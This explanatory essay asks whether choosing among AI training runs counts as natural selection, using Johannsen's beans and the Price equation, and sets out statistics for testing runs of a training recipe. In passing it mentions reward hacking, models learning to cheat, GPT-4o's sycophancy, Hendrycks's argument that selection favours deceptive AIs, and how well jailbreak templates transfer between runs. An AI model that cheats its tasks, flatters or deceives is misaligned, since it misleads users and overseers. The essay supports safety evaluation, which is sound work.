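Choosing among runs can be natural selection on standing variation, but only if later models inherit something from the chosen run. Two of the usual conditions for natural selection hold almost automatically, because runs differ and developers keep only some of them. Later models inherit part of the chosen run's advantage if the developer builds on its weights, but not if the developer trains the same recipe again from scratch.

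### The conditions for natural selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known statement of the conditions for natural selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behavior. Different types survive and reproduce at different rates. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations, so success is partly heritable. While all three hold, the population will evolve.

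Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so inheritance can be cultural as well as genetic. Individuals also don't have to compete for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with unlimited food undergo natural selection if one divides faster than the other. Molecules can evolve too. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which an enzyme helped RNA molecules copy themselves, and occasional copying errors produced new types. When the researchers added a substance that interfered with copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original type took 4.1 minutes.

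Natural selection requires copying as well as variation. Lewontin reports a view of life's origin in which the first complex molecules formed without using earlier ones as templates. On this view, they had no heredity, so natural selection could not act on them, however much they differed.

Later versions of the conditions require the trait to be heritable, but not success itself. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives an example in which height is heritable and tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, but height makes no difference to success in the next. The population still becomes taller. He also argues that variation doesn't have to be random, and that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance in biology. A developer's deliberate choice of a run can therefore count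 as natural selection.

Breeders combine selection and inheritance in the *breeder's equation*:

R = h²S.

S is the average of the selected parents minus the average of the whole population. R, the response, is the average of the offspring minus the average of the population their parents came from. The heritability h² (one quantity, despite the square) is the share of S that reappears in the offspring. If the selected plants average 10 cm taller than the population and h² is 0.4, their offspring should average about 4 cm taller than that population.

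One way to measure heritability is to plot offspring's trait values against their parents' and take the slope of the best-fitting line, which equals the covariance of parent and offspring divided by the variance among parents. This method needs no assumption about genes, so it works for AI models too.

### Are differences between runs standing variation?

Barrett and Schluter (2008), in *Adaptation from standing genetic variation*, define standing genetic variation as the presence of more than one allele, or version of a gene, at the same place in the genome within a population. When conditions change, the population can adapt through alleles it already has or through new mutations. Adaptation from existing alleles is usually faster, because they are available immediately and start out more common than new mutations. They are also older, so past selection may have removed the most harmful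 ones.

A developer who trains ten runs and then applies a new test is choosing among differences that existed before the test, while one who trains a run, rejects it and trains another is closer to a population waiting for a mutation. If each run has a 10% chance of having a desired trait, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten runs trained side by side has it. Training one at a time until a run has the trait takes ten runs on average. Having the runs ready in advance mainly saves time, since the number of runs per success is about the same either way.

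Some standing variation has no visible effect until conditions change. Barrett and Schluter call this *cryptic genetic variation*, and Florida's oldfield mice may be an example. Mainland mice have dark coats that match the soil, while those on pale barrier islands less than 6,000 years old have much lighter coats. Two genes control most of the difference, and mice with two dark copies of one gene are dark regardless of the other. A light version of the second gene could therefore have persisted on the mainland without visible effect until mice reached the islands, although nobody had confirmed that mainland mice carry it when Barrett and Schluter wrote.

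The 100 copies of BERT in McCoy and colleagues' experiment resemble this case because their differences appeared only on sentences in which word order mattered.

The comparison with genetics is loose, though. Many animals in a population carry the same allele, and sexual reproduction reshuffles alleles into new combinations. Each run has its own complete set of weights, with nothing that clearly corresponds to a shared allele. More importantly, offspring inherit alleles, whereas a difference between two runs may not carry over to any later model.

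### Johannsen's beans

The Danish plant physiologist Wilhelm Johannsen showed how selection can fail even when individuals differ a great deal. He worked with princess beans, which fertilize themselves, so the descendants of one plant are almost identical genetically. He called such a group a *pure line*.

*William Johannsen and the Genotype Concept* (Churchill, 1974) describes the experiments. Johannsen collected 5,000 seeds in the fall of 1900. The next spring he planted the 25 lightest, the 25 heaviest and 100 of about average weight. The offspring of unusually light or heavy seeds also differed from the average, but by less than their parents had.

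Sengbusch's *The Behaviour of Genes in Populations* reproduces Johannsen's figures for a variety of brown beans. Parent beans in the heaviest class weighed 3.5 times as much as those in the lightest, and their offspring weighed 28% more on average. In absolute terms, about a quarter of the difference between the parents reappeared in the offspring, so a breeder who planted only the heaviest beans would have grown somewhat heavier ones.

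In 1902 Johannsen planted all the seeds from 19 of the plants grown the year before, keeping each plant's descendants as a separate line. Within a line, the weight of the parent bean made no significant difference to the average weight of its offspring, which depended on the line. Sengbusch adds that Johannsen went on planting the lightest and heaviest beans within pure lines for several generations without changing the average.

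Selection had worked in the mixed population because heavy beans tended to come from heavier lines. Within a line, beans differed in weight for reasons such as the pod's position on the plant, which affects how much nourishment a seed gets. The offspring of a well-placed bean did not inherit its position.

Choosing a run and then retraining from scratch with the same recipe is like selecting a bean from a pure line. The recipe corresponds to the line, each run to a bean, and chance events in training to the position of the pod. The new run is another bean from the same line, so its expected behavior is the recipe's average, however good the chosen run was.

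Chang and colleagues found that keeping the seed hardly helps unless the arithmetic is fully deterministic, so whether a seed can carry a trait into the next run depends on the hardware and software.

A developer also can't tell from the spread of scores whether the differences are heritable. Johannsen had the same problem with beans, which led him to coin "phenotype" and "genotype" in 1909. According to Dietrich and DiMarco (2026), in *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction*, "phenotype" originally meant the average around which a group's measurements cluster, not the traits of one organism. Johannsen argued that a population with one smooth distribution could contain several genotypes. In one of his diagrams, the separate distributions of five lines add up to a single smooth curve. Similarly, a developer with 20 candidates whose failure rates form one smooth curve might have 20 runs of one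 recipe, or four runs each of five recipes with different averages. Retraining with the best candidate's recipe would preserve some of its lead only in the second case.

The comparison with beans is limited because a bean's extra weight doesn't change its genes, while a run's parameters store the results of the chance events that shaped it. If the developer copies those parameters, the next model can inherit differences that arose by chance.

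### An example with five runs

Suppose a developer trains a model five times with the same recipe, and the resulting assistants comply with 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of harmful requests. Assume the test is accurate enough that we can ignore luck in the scores. The average compliance rate is 6%. The developer keeps only the 2% run, so S is 2 − 6 = −4 percentage points.

If the developer now retrains from scratch, h² is zero, so the response to selection is also zero and the next run has an expected failure rate of 6%. That run could reach 2% again, but the developer's earlier choice doesn't change the probability that it will.

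Now suppose the developer keeps the base model underneath the 2% assistant and repeats only the post-training, with a new seed. Each assistant's failure rate is the sum of three parts:

failure rate = recipe average + b + p,

where b is the effect of its pretraining run and p is the effect of its post-training. The new assistant has the same b and a new p. If b and p are independent, the heritability is

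h² = Var(b) / [Var(b) + Var(p)].

Chang and colleagues attributed 32% of the variance in non-refusal rates to the base model, 19% to the post-training seed, and the remaining 49% to the pretraining dataset. The dataset does not vary here because all five runs share a recipe, so h² = 32/(32 + 19), or about 0.63. The response to selection is 0.63 × (−4) = −2.5 points, which gives the next assistant an expected failure rate of about 3.5%.

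The 3.5% is a rough estimate calculated from those shares, not a measured result. The least favorable ends of the shares' wide intervals give a heritability of 0.30 and an expected failure rate of 4.8%, while the most favorable ends give 0.84 and 2.6%. The underlying models also have only 1 billion weights.

A developer may prefer to continue training the finished 2% assistant. The figure of 0.63 is then only a stand-in, because Chang and colleagues compared repeated post-trainings of a base model and did not train finished assistants further. The real persistence could be higher, because the finished weights also contain the effect of the first post-training, or lower, if the new training pushes all models toward the same behavior.

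Heritability also depends on the trait. Which prompts a model refuses seems to be more heritable than how often it refuses. Refusal patterns have a correlation of 0.984 between assistants that share a base model and 0.811 between those that don't. This implies that the base model accounts for about 92% of the variation in refusal patterns within a recipe: (0.984 − 0.811)/(1 − 0.811). Chang and colleagues could therefore use refusals to identify an assistant's base model. They took one assistant from each of 75 base models and compared its refusals with those of another set of 75 assistants built on the same base models. The closest match had the right base model every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts.

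A second round of selection among post-training seeds would not work as well. After the developer settles on one base model, all assistants built on it have the same b. In the example, p has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the best of five new assistants might have a failure rate near 1.5%. But if the developer then repeats the post-training from the base model, the expected rate goes back to 3.5%. The base model has become a pure line, and further progress requires either new differences between base models or building on the finished assistant's weights.

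### The same choices in Price's terms

The Price equation gives an exact account of how an average changes from one generation to the next:

ΔZ̄ = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ).

Z is the trait, here the failure rate, and ΔZ̄ is the change in its average. The relative fitness w is a parent's number of offspring divided by the average number per parent. The first term is negative if runs with low failure rates have more successors. In the second term, ΔZ is the difference between a parent and the average of its offspring, and E_w is an average that gives more weight to parents with more offspring.

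In the example, the 2% run has one successor and the other four have none. The average is 0.2 successors per run, so w is 5 for the chosen run and 0 for the rest. Then

Cov(w, Z) = average of wZ − (average of w × average of Z) = (5 × 2)/5 − 1 × 6 = −4.

This first term is the same whatever the developer does next. The second is the difference between the chosen run and its successor.

| How the developer makes the next model | First term | Second term | Total change | Expected failure rate |
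|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | −4 | +4 | 0 | 6% |
| Repeat post-training on the chosen base model | −4 | +1.5 | −2.5 | 3.5% |
| Copy the chosen assistant exactly | −4 | 0 | −4 | 2% |

Described this way, retraining from scratch consists of strong selection that failed inheritance then cancels out. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers a version of the equation that gives a different impression:

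ΔZ̄ = Cov(w, Z′) + E(ΔZ),

where Z′ is the average trait that a parent's offspring have or would have, and the second average now gives all parents equal weight. If the developer retrains from scratch, every run would have a successor with the same expected rate of 6%, so Z′ doesn't vary and the first term is zero. If the developer keeps the base model, the first term is −2.5. In both cases the second term is zero.

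Okasha concludes that natural selection requires a link between a parent's success and its offspring's traits, which retraining from scratch does not provide. Godfrey-Smith replies that neither version completely separates selection from inheritance, because each has a term that mixes the two. Both versions give the same total, so this disagreement does not affect what the developer should expect from the next model.

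The Price equation also shows why variation, selection and inheritance don't guarantee a change in a trait's average. Godfrey-Smith discusses an example by the philosopher Robert Brandon in which richer individuals have more children and wealth is heritable, but children tend to be poorer than their parents. The two effects cancel, and average wealth stays the same.

Something similar could happen during further training, since even harmless fine-tuning made Fraser and colleagues' models more harmful. If later training added 2.5 points to every model's failure rate, the successor to the 2% run would have an expected rate of 6% instead of 3.5%, and the average would appear unchanged. But choosing that run would still have lowered the expected rate, which would otherwise have been 8.5%.

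An average heritability may also be wrong for the particular run a developer picks. Godfrey-Smith imagines a population in which tall parents generally have tall offspring, but the tall individual with by far the most offspring has shorter ones. Height is heritable in this population, but average height doesn't change from one generation to the next. The run with the lowest failure rate might similarly owe more to luck in post-training than most runs do. Its base model would then pass on less than 63% of its lead.

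### Other ways for models to inherit traits

In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers to a set of questions. The new model can start from random weights and still acquire some of the older model's behavior, so distillation is more like cultural inheritance than genetic inheritance. How much of that behavior the new model acquires depends on which questions the developer uses.

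In the earlier example of birds and cars, a teacher that relies on shape and one that relies on background would give the same answers about ordinary photographs, so a student trained only on those answers could not inherit the difference. Real models rarely produce exactly the same outputs, so they may pass on more than this example suggests.

*Model merging* combines the weights of several models, as the K2-Horizon team did with its five specialists. The merged model has several parents, but it doesn't necessarily behave like their average. Merging the runs with 2% and 4% failure rates might not give a 3% rate, because behavior doesn't change in proportion to the weights. Separately pretrained runs may not merge well at all, because of the high loss barriers that Kwok and colleagues found between networks that diverged early in training. Models trained from the same checkpoint should merge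 better, but they have fewer inherited differences to combine.

Copying in deployment gives almost perfect inheritance, because a company can run one checkpoint on thousands of machines and every copy has the same weights. The important difference between models is how quickly their copies multiply. Godfrey-Smith describes two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two, one more often than the other. If the first type doubles every day and the second every two days, one individual of the first type will have 1,024 descendants after ten days, and one of the second will have 32. If customers started new copies of two released models at those rates, the first model would soon account for most of the copies.

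Copying changes which models people use but doesn't change the models themselves. When only one checkpoint is left, selection has no variation to act on. Evolution could continue only if developers trained the copies further, or if the copies kept learning after release and became different from one another.

Developers can also pass on recipes. If candidates differ in their data, rewards or training methods, retraining with the winner's recipe preserves the part of its advantage that came from those differences. Suppose the five assistants had each used a different pretraining dataset, and Chang and colleagues' shares of variance applied to them. The dataset would account for 49% of the variance, so retraining from scratch on the winner's dataset would give an expected failure rate of 6 − 0.49 × 4, or about 4%. Keeping the winner's base model as well would preserve 49% + 32% = 81% of its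 lead and give about 2.8%. The interval for the dataset's share runs from 12% to 70%, so the expected failure rate after retraining from scratch could be anywhere from 3.2% to 5.5%.

Choosing between recipes is equivalent to choosing between bean lines, which did work for Johannsen. It also fits Lewontin's view that selection can act on populations as well as individuals. A recipe defines a population of possible runs, and developers reproduce it whenever they reuse it, with or without changes.

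Selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Lewontin describes a fungus in which an abnormal particle inside the cell multiplies at the expense of the normal kind. Organisms that contain only abnormal particles die, which keeps the abnormal kind from taking over. Similarly, reinforcement learning can favor cheating within a run because attempts that cheat score higher, while the developer discards runs that have learned to cheat. Which effect is stronger depends on how often the developer detects the cheating and whether the next model comes from one of the surviving runs.

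### Which definitions does it satisfy?

The loosest definitions count differences in survival alone. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which one type dies more often because it is worse at fighting disease, and nobody reproduces during that period. The population's makeup changes because of a trait, and some biologists would call this natural selection. John Endler's definition, for example, explicitly includes changes between age groups within one generation. On this view, discarding four of five runs could count even if the developer never trained another model. But Endler also requires the trait to be heritable, so choosing among runs would not meet his definition if the developer could only retrain from scratch.

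Godfrey-Smith mostly rejects the idea that such culling is enough. In his definition, evolution by natural selection is change that occurs because individuals vary, the variation causes them to reproduce at different rates, and their offspring inherit it. He requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others in the parents' generation. Repeating post-training on the chosen base model meets this standard, but retraining with the same recipe does not.

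A stricter view reserves the term "natural selection" for cumulative selection, in which many rounds build on one another. Cumulative selection can produce results that no single generation would contain, whereas a developer who picks the best of five runs gets a model that already existed. Godfrey-Smith does not restrict the term this way, but notes that some discussions of Darwinism focus on cumulative selection.

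The table applies these three standards to the main cases. The first column counts survival differences as selection even if nothing is heritable, which is looser than Endler's definition.

| What the developer does | Survival is enough | Offspring must inherit the trait | Many rounds must build on one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the best run and trains no successor | Yes | No | No |
| Keeps the best run, then retrains its recipe with a new seed | Yes | No | No |
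| Repeats post-training on the best run's base model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chooses the best of several recipes and reuses it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeps adding new variants to the best model or recipe and choosing again | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first row would change if each deployed copy counted as offspring, since copies inherit everything. Godfrey-Smith warns against drawing such borders too sharply. The clearest cases of natural selection include reproduction and last for many generations, and shorter fragments of the process are weaker cases. By that standard, years of choosing among recipes and building on earlier models is a much better case than choosing once among seeds, which is marginal.

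In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes the broadest case that selection is at work. He argues that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, and that competition between companies and between militaries will favor systems that are good at gaining influence, including selfish or deceptive ones. The population in his argument is all the AI systems that many developers build over many years, and inheritance includes any way new systems carry over features of successful older ones.

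Johannsen's experiment does not refute this argument, because developers reuse recipes, data and weights. But it suggests that chance differences between runs matter less to long-term evolution than differences between recipes, unless developers build later models on the chosen weights. The argument's step from selection to the spread of selfish traits is more doubtful. Lewontin's conditions imply that some traits will become more common, but not which ones. A market that rewards reliable systems, or a developer who rejects deceptive ones, could make selfish traits less common.

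To tell which traits selection favors, we have to know why some models succeed. For Godfrey-Smith, selection acts on a trait only if differences in that trait help cause differences in reproduction. A trait can also spread by accident, or because it accompanies another trait that helps. If a developer picks a run for its coding ability and the run also happens to flatter users, selection has acted only on coding ability, though flattery spreads too.

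Users probably preferred the April 2025 update of GPT-4o partly because it flattered them. If so, the A/B test selected for flattery itself, and further rounds of the same test would have tended to select for more of it. OpenAI's later tests for sycophancy selected against flattery.

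## What does testing one trained model establish?

Testing one trained model can establish how that model and its exact copies behave on inputs like those in the test. It gives much weaker evidence about the training recipe, because another run of the same recipe can produce a model that behaves differently. A claim about a recipe, a training method or the next version of a model therefore usually needs evidence from several runs.

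### Checkpoints and recipes

Sellam and colleagues distinguish an artifact (one particular trained model) from the procedure that produced it. Most published work on BERT used a few released checkpoints, so it was hard to know whether a finding came from BERT's design or from a quirk of those checkpoints.

A company releasing a model mainly needs to know about the checkpoint it releases, since its customers use copies of the same weights. If that checkpoint refuses 98% of a certain kind of harmful request, how models trained with other seeds would have behaved doesn't matter to those customers. The result still depends on the test settings, because changing the standing instructions or sampling temperature can change a model's behavior without changing its weights.

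A small test can give a misleading score even for a single checkpoint. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on sets of mathematics problems, changing only the random numbers used to generate answers. Scores varied by up to 15 points on a set of 30 problems and up to 13 points on a set of 40. The paper describes variation this large as a standard deviation, but independent sampling on 30 problems can't give a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the larger figures are probably ranges. Averaging over repeated answers reduces this noise without any training.

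One tested model can also be enough to show that its recipe can produce a model that cheats on its tasks, but not that the recipe rarely does so. If the model doesn't cheat, the recipe could still produce cheating models in up to 95% of runs (the upper bound at 95% confidence).

### One model per recipe

Chang and colleagues used their 150 assistants, built from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, to estimate how well one model represents its recipe. They measured the average rate at which models failed to refuse adversarial prompts. One model's rate estimated its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. The recipes' averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the error was about as large as the variation between recipes that a researcher would be trying to measure.

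The researchers then ranked pairs of recipes using one model from each. In 23.4% of these comparisons, this ranking reversed the one based on each recipe's six-model average. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Each average includes the model being compared, so the error rate against the recipes' true order is probably a little higher.

With one model per recipe, the difference between two recipes has a standard error of 3.44 × √2 = 4.9 points, so it would have to reach about 9.5 points to be significant at the 5% level. With three base models per recipe, each post-trained once, the standard error of each recipe's mean falls to 1.99 points and the required difference falls to about 5.5 points.

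Repeating only the post-training is cheaper but helps much less. As calculated earlier, the base model accounts for about 63% of the variance in non-refusal rates within a recipe, which leaves 37% for the post-training seed. For B base models, each post-trained P times, the standard error is therefore about

3.44 × √[0.63/B + 0.37/(B × P)].

| Base models | Post-trainings of each | Standard error (points) |
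|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.98 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.80 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 2.72 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 |

An error of about 2.7 points remains however many assistants a developer builds on one base model, because they all share whatever is unusual about that model. The exact figure is uncertain, since the wide intervals around the variance shares allow anything from about 1.9 to 3.2 points. The shares also come from rates corrected for the automatic judge's mistakes, while the 3.44 does not.

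### Why the run is the unit

A developer can't solve this problem by asking one model more questions. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes *pseudoreplication*, the mistake of counting related observations as independent. In the tutorial's example, a researcher simulates a network once, records the delays of a million data packets and calculates a tiny standard error from a sample size of one million. All the packets share the same simulated conditions, so the researcher has observed one simulation a million times. The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to one number, such as its average delay, and calculate the statistics from those numbers.

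The same applies to a recipe. If a developer trains R models and tests them on the same questions, the error in the recipe's estimated average is roughly

√[(standard deviation between runs)²/R + (error from the choice of questions)²].

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across training runs, and a test of 1,000 questions adds an error of 1 point. With one run, the total error is √(9 + 1) = 3.2 points. Using 10,000 questions lowers it only to 3.0, but training three models and averaging their scores on the original 1,000 questions lowers it to 2.0.

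Extra checkpoints from one run don't count as extra runs either. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats checkpoints from the same run as repeated measurements and groups them by run when calculating standard errors. The paper also has fewer runs for larger models. Some of its small models have up to five seeds, while most of its main designs with 7 billion weights have two or three, and one has a single run.

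*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) shows that a single seed can make more training data appear to help when it doesn't. With the original seed, the error score fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew, but the whole improvement came from about 14 of the 1,000 test items. Three new seeds at each of the four training-set sizes gave average scores between 0.0397 and 0.0407, with no sign that more data helped.

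### Training noise and question noise

In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek fine-tuning study, training variation was about 2.5 times as large as variation from the choice of questions. Training variation had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, while the choice of questions gave a 95% margin of ±3.4 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.7 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate a ratio of roughly two, but they compare the standard deviation with the 95% margin instead of the standard error.

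Three runs are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. The 95% interval for the standard deviation between runs is 2.3 to 27.7 points, and it assumes a normal distribution, which may not fit two similar scores and one much lower one. Still, the lower end of the interval is above 1.7 points.

Because of this result, Kirouane and Petrocheilos abandoned five conclusions they had already written down. They also compared one of their methods for choosing data with random selection, and had predicted a gain of more than 2 points. A model trained on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning scored 69.5, and one trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples scored 69.0.

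One effect on accuracy did remain, a 6.9-point difference linked to a second phase of training and estimated from 15 separately trained models (p = 0.0008). This difference is smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the best and worst of the three seeds, but averaging over many runs can reveal an effect that comparing two runs would miss.

Other effects were so large that a single run would have been enough to show them. The original model's reasoning had a median length of 1,010 words, while the three seeds of the fine-tuned model had medians of 132, 148 and 152. No plausible difference between seeds would hide a change of that size. A developer can therefore sometimes learn about a recipe from one run, provided there is independent evidence of how much runs vary.

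*From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) trained a model of Latin sentences with three seeds and tested it on the *De Trinitate*. It reports that training variation and question variation were of similar size, but it too compares standard deviations between seeds with 95% margins. For how often the model's first search result was correct, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.029 and the margin was about 0.03, so training variation was again about twice as large when both are expressed as standard deviations. The model's lead over its competitors, roughly 0.12, was large enough to hold despite both kinds of variation. Training variation isn't always the larger of the two, however. In the ten runs with 7 billion weights that Madaan and colleagues trained, question variation was larger on most tests. A developer can't safely assume which is larger without repeating some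 runs.

### Resampling runs and questions

Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap to account for both kinds of variation. An ordinary bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected. The Multi-Bootstrap does this for the runs and the test questions at the same time:

1. Arrange the results in a table with one row per question and one column per run.
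2. Draw as many runs as there are in the table, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Draw the same number of questions as in the original test, again with replacement.
4. Score each drawn run on the drawn questions and average the scores over the runs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 1,000, and use the spread of the averages to calculate a confidence interval.

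Suppose three models answer four questions, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The models score 75%, 50% and 75%, for an average of 67%. One round of resampling might draw models B, B and C and questions 1, 3, 3 and 4. On those questions, model B scores 50% and model C scores 75%, so the average for this round is (50 + 50 + 75)/3 = 58%.

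To compare two recipes, the researcher calculates the difference between their averages in each round. The share of rounds in which the supposedly better recipe does worse is a one-sided p-value. If the models being compared come from the same base models, as when the researcher gives each base model extra training, each round uses the same draw of base models for both recipes. Otherwise, the researcher draws each recipe's runs separately. If each pretraining run has several fine-tuned versions, the researcher first averages their scores so that they don't count as separate pretraining runs.

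Sellam and colleagues used this method to test whether swapping male and female pronouns throughout pretraining reduced gender bias more than adding a short period of such training at the end. They compared 25 runs of each kind on a test covering 60 occupations. The bias correlation was 0.064 lower in the runs with swapping throughout pretraining.

| What the bootstrap resamples | p-value |
|---|---|
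| Runs and occupations | 0.132 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Runs only | 0.005 |

A researcher who resampled only the runs would have reported a clear benefit. The full method shows that the result could easily depend on which 60 occupations were in the test, so having enough runs doesn't make up for having too few questions.

The method also can't provide information about runs that nobody trained. With one run, step 2 draws the same model every time, so the result reflects only the choice of questions. With three runs, one round in nine contains three copies of the same model, and the method underestimates the variance between runs by about a third on average. The guarantee that Sellam and colleagues prove applies only as the numbers of runs and questions both become large.

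### What a few runs can prove

A *permutation test* is often a better choice for a handful of runs. It starts by assuming that the treatment makes no difference, which would make the labels on the runs arbitrary. The researcher lists every way of dividing the runs into groups of the original sizes and counts how many give a difference at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is that count divided by the total number of divisions.

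*Shallow Beliefs* uses this test because the error bars in its main chart are calculated across answers rather than runs, so they could understate the variation between runs. Its main comparison gave a p-value of 0.008 (1 in 126), the smallest this test can give with groups of four and five runs.

That value is for a two-sided test, which counts large differences in either direction. When the groups are the same size, swapping their labels always gives an equally large difference in the other direction, so at least two divisions count. With groups of four and five, the largest differences in the two directions usually aren't the same size, so the count can be as low as one.

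| Runs in each group | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 4 and 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With three runs per group, this test can't reach the usual 5% threshold however large the effect is, but the results can still be useful evidence. In Zheng and colleagues' programming experiment, which had three seeds per recipe, a t-test on the share of programs that ran out of time or memory gives a p-value below 0.001. But a t-test assumes that results are normally distributed across runs, which is a poor assumption for reward hacking if most runs end with the model cheating almost always or almost never.

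Krishnamachari recommends ten runs as a practical minimum and considers 30 comfortable. Few of the experiments on large language models described above included even ten.

### Retesting and reporting

A developer who repeats pretraining should treat the result as a new model and test it again in full. Chang and colleagues studied prompts that got past a model's safety training at least nine times in ten. Such a prompt was equally reliable against another assistant built on the same base model in 75.0% of cases, and against an assistant from another pretraining run on the same data in 60.9% of cases.

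Rankings of attacks changed even more. The researchers compared 91 templates, which are reusable texts wrapped around a harmful request to get a model to comply. The same template worked best against both assistants in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs from separate pretraining runs. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one assistant, the order reversed on the second assistant 2.2% of the time if the two shared a base model and 25.3% of the time if they came from separate runs. A developer who defends the next model only against the attacks that worked best on the last one could easily miss its main weaknesses. Chang and colleagues conclude that a new pretraining run may need its own red-teaming, in which people search for ways to make the model misbehave.

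Repeating only the post-training changes less, but the resulting model still needs its own test. A different template became the best in a third of those pairs, although measurement noise caused some of these changes. The post-training seed can also shift the overall refusal rate by several points.

If a developer chooses among several candidates, the winner also needs a test that played no part in the choice. Testing it on new questions of the same kind corrects for regression to the mean. Testing other traits can reveal problems that the developer did not consider when choosing or that the choice made worse. If the developer then switches candidates because of any of these results, those results have become part of the selection, and the new winner needs another fresh test.

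Reports should also state how many candidates the developer tried. Suppose two developers each release a model that complies with 2% of harmful requests on a large, fresh test. One trained only that model, while the other trained the five assistants in the earlier example, whose rates ranged from 2% to 10%, and released the best. The test is equally good evidence about both released models, but only the second developer has reason to expect a rate of about 6%, the average of all five, from the next run. Leaving the four rejected models out of the report would omit most of the evidence for that estimate and make the recipe look much safer than it is.

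Besides the number of candidates, readers need to know whether the candidates differed by seed, recipe or length of training, which tests the developer used to choose among them, and what the rejected candidates scored. For experiments, Krishnamachari recommends choosing one main measure and a list of test conditions before seeing any results, then reporting the results for all of them, including those where the new method doesn't win. A developer could similarly write down the rule for selecting a release before testing the candidates.

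### The cost of more runs

One objection to repeating large training runs to improve a statistic is that it would be too expensive. Madaan and colleagues used about 15,000 A100-hours for each run of a model with only 7 billion weights. By the earlier estimate, one run of a model ten times larger on a modern amount of data would take about 11 million A100-hours.

The cost of training is a strong objection to requiring several full runs before every release, but not to retesting. Running Madaan and colleagues' 13 benchmarks took about 28 GPU-hours per checkpoint, or 0.2% of the compute used to train it. Human red-teaming costs more, but it doesn't require a second training run either. A developer who makes claims only about the released checkpoint can support them without training it again.

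The best use of limited compute depends on which base models a claim about a recipe covers. If a developer wants to know whether a new post-training method works on one particular base model, repeating the post-training is the right experiment. If the claim also covers future base models, repeating the post-training is a poor substitute for pretraining more of them. In Chang and colleagues' study, pretraining a model with 1 billion weights took about 745 hours on H200 GPUs, and post-training took about 30. A developer could therefore repeat the post-training about 25 times with the GPU time needed for one more pretraining run. By the formula above, those repeats would lower the error from 3.44 points to about 2.8, while a second base model, post-trained once, would lower it to 2.4.

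Checkpoints from the end of one run take even less extra compute, because training produces them anyway. Heineman and colleagues found that variation between late checkpoints was closely related, across benchmarks, to the variation from different initial weights (R² = 0.82) and different data orders (R² = 0.86). But those benchmarks tested only ability. Late checkpoints can't show what a model would have learned in a different run. For example, if a model never finds a reward hack during training, its last 30 checkpoints may all have a hacking rate of zero, even if half of the other runs of the same recipe would produce models that hack.

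Another option is a finer measure, such as the probability a model gives to its chosen answer instead of whether that answer is right. Madaan and colleagues report that, on a set of science questions, this raised the ratio of the average score to the standard deviation between runs from 46 to 382. Most of that gain is misleading, because the average includes what a model would get by chance. Subtracting a chance level of 25% from both averages leaves ratios of about 17 and 26.

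Shortening the test saves little and can make comparisons between runs much noisier. When Madaan and colleagues replaced HellaSwag's 10,042 questions with a selected set of 100, the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.21 points to more than 2.

Developers can also repeat small runs and assume that large ones vary in a similar way. Heineman and colleagues tested a related assumption, that the better of two datasets for a small model is also better for a larger one. This held more often on benchmarks where the differences between models were large compared with the noise, but the larger models in that test had only 1 billion weights. Small models are a less reliable guide to behavior that depends on advanced abilities. If a model is too weak to find a loophole in its tests, repeating its training won't show how often a stronger model would exploit that loophole.
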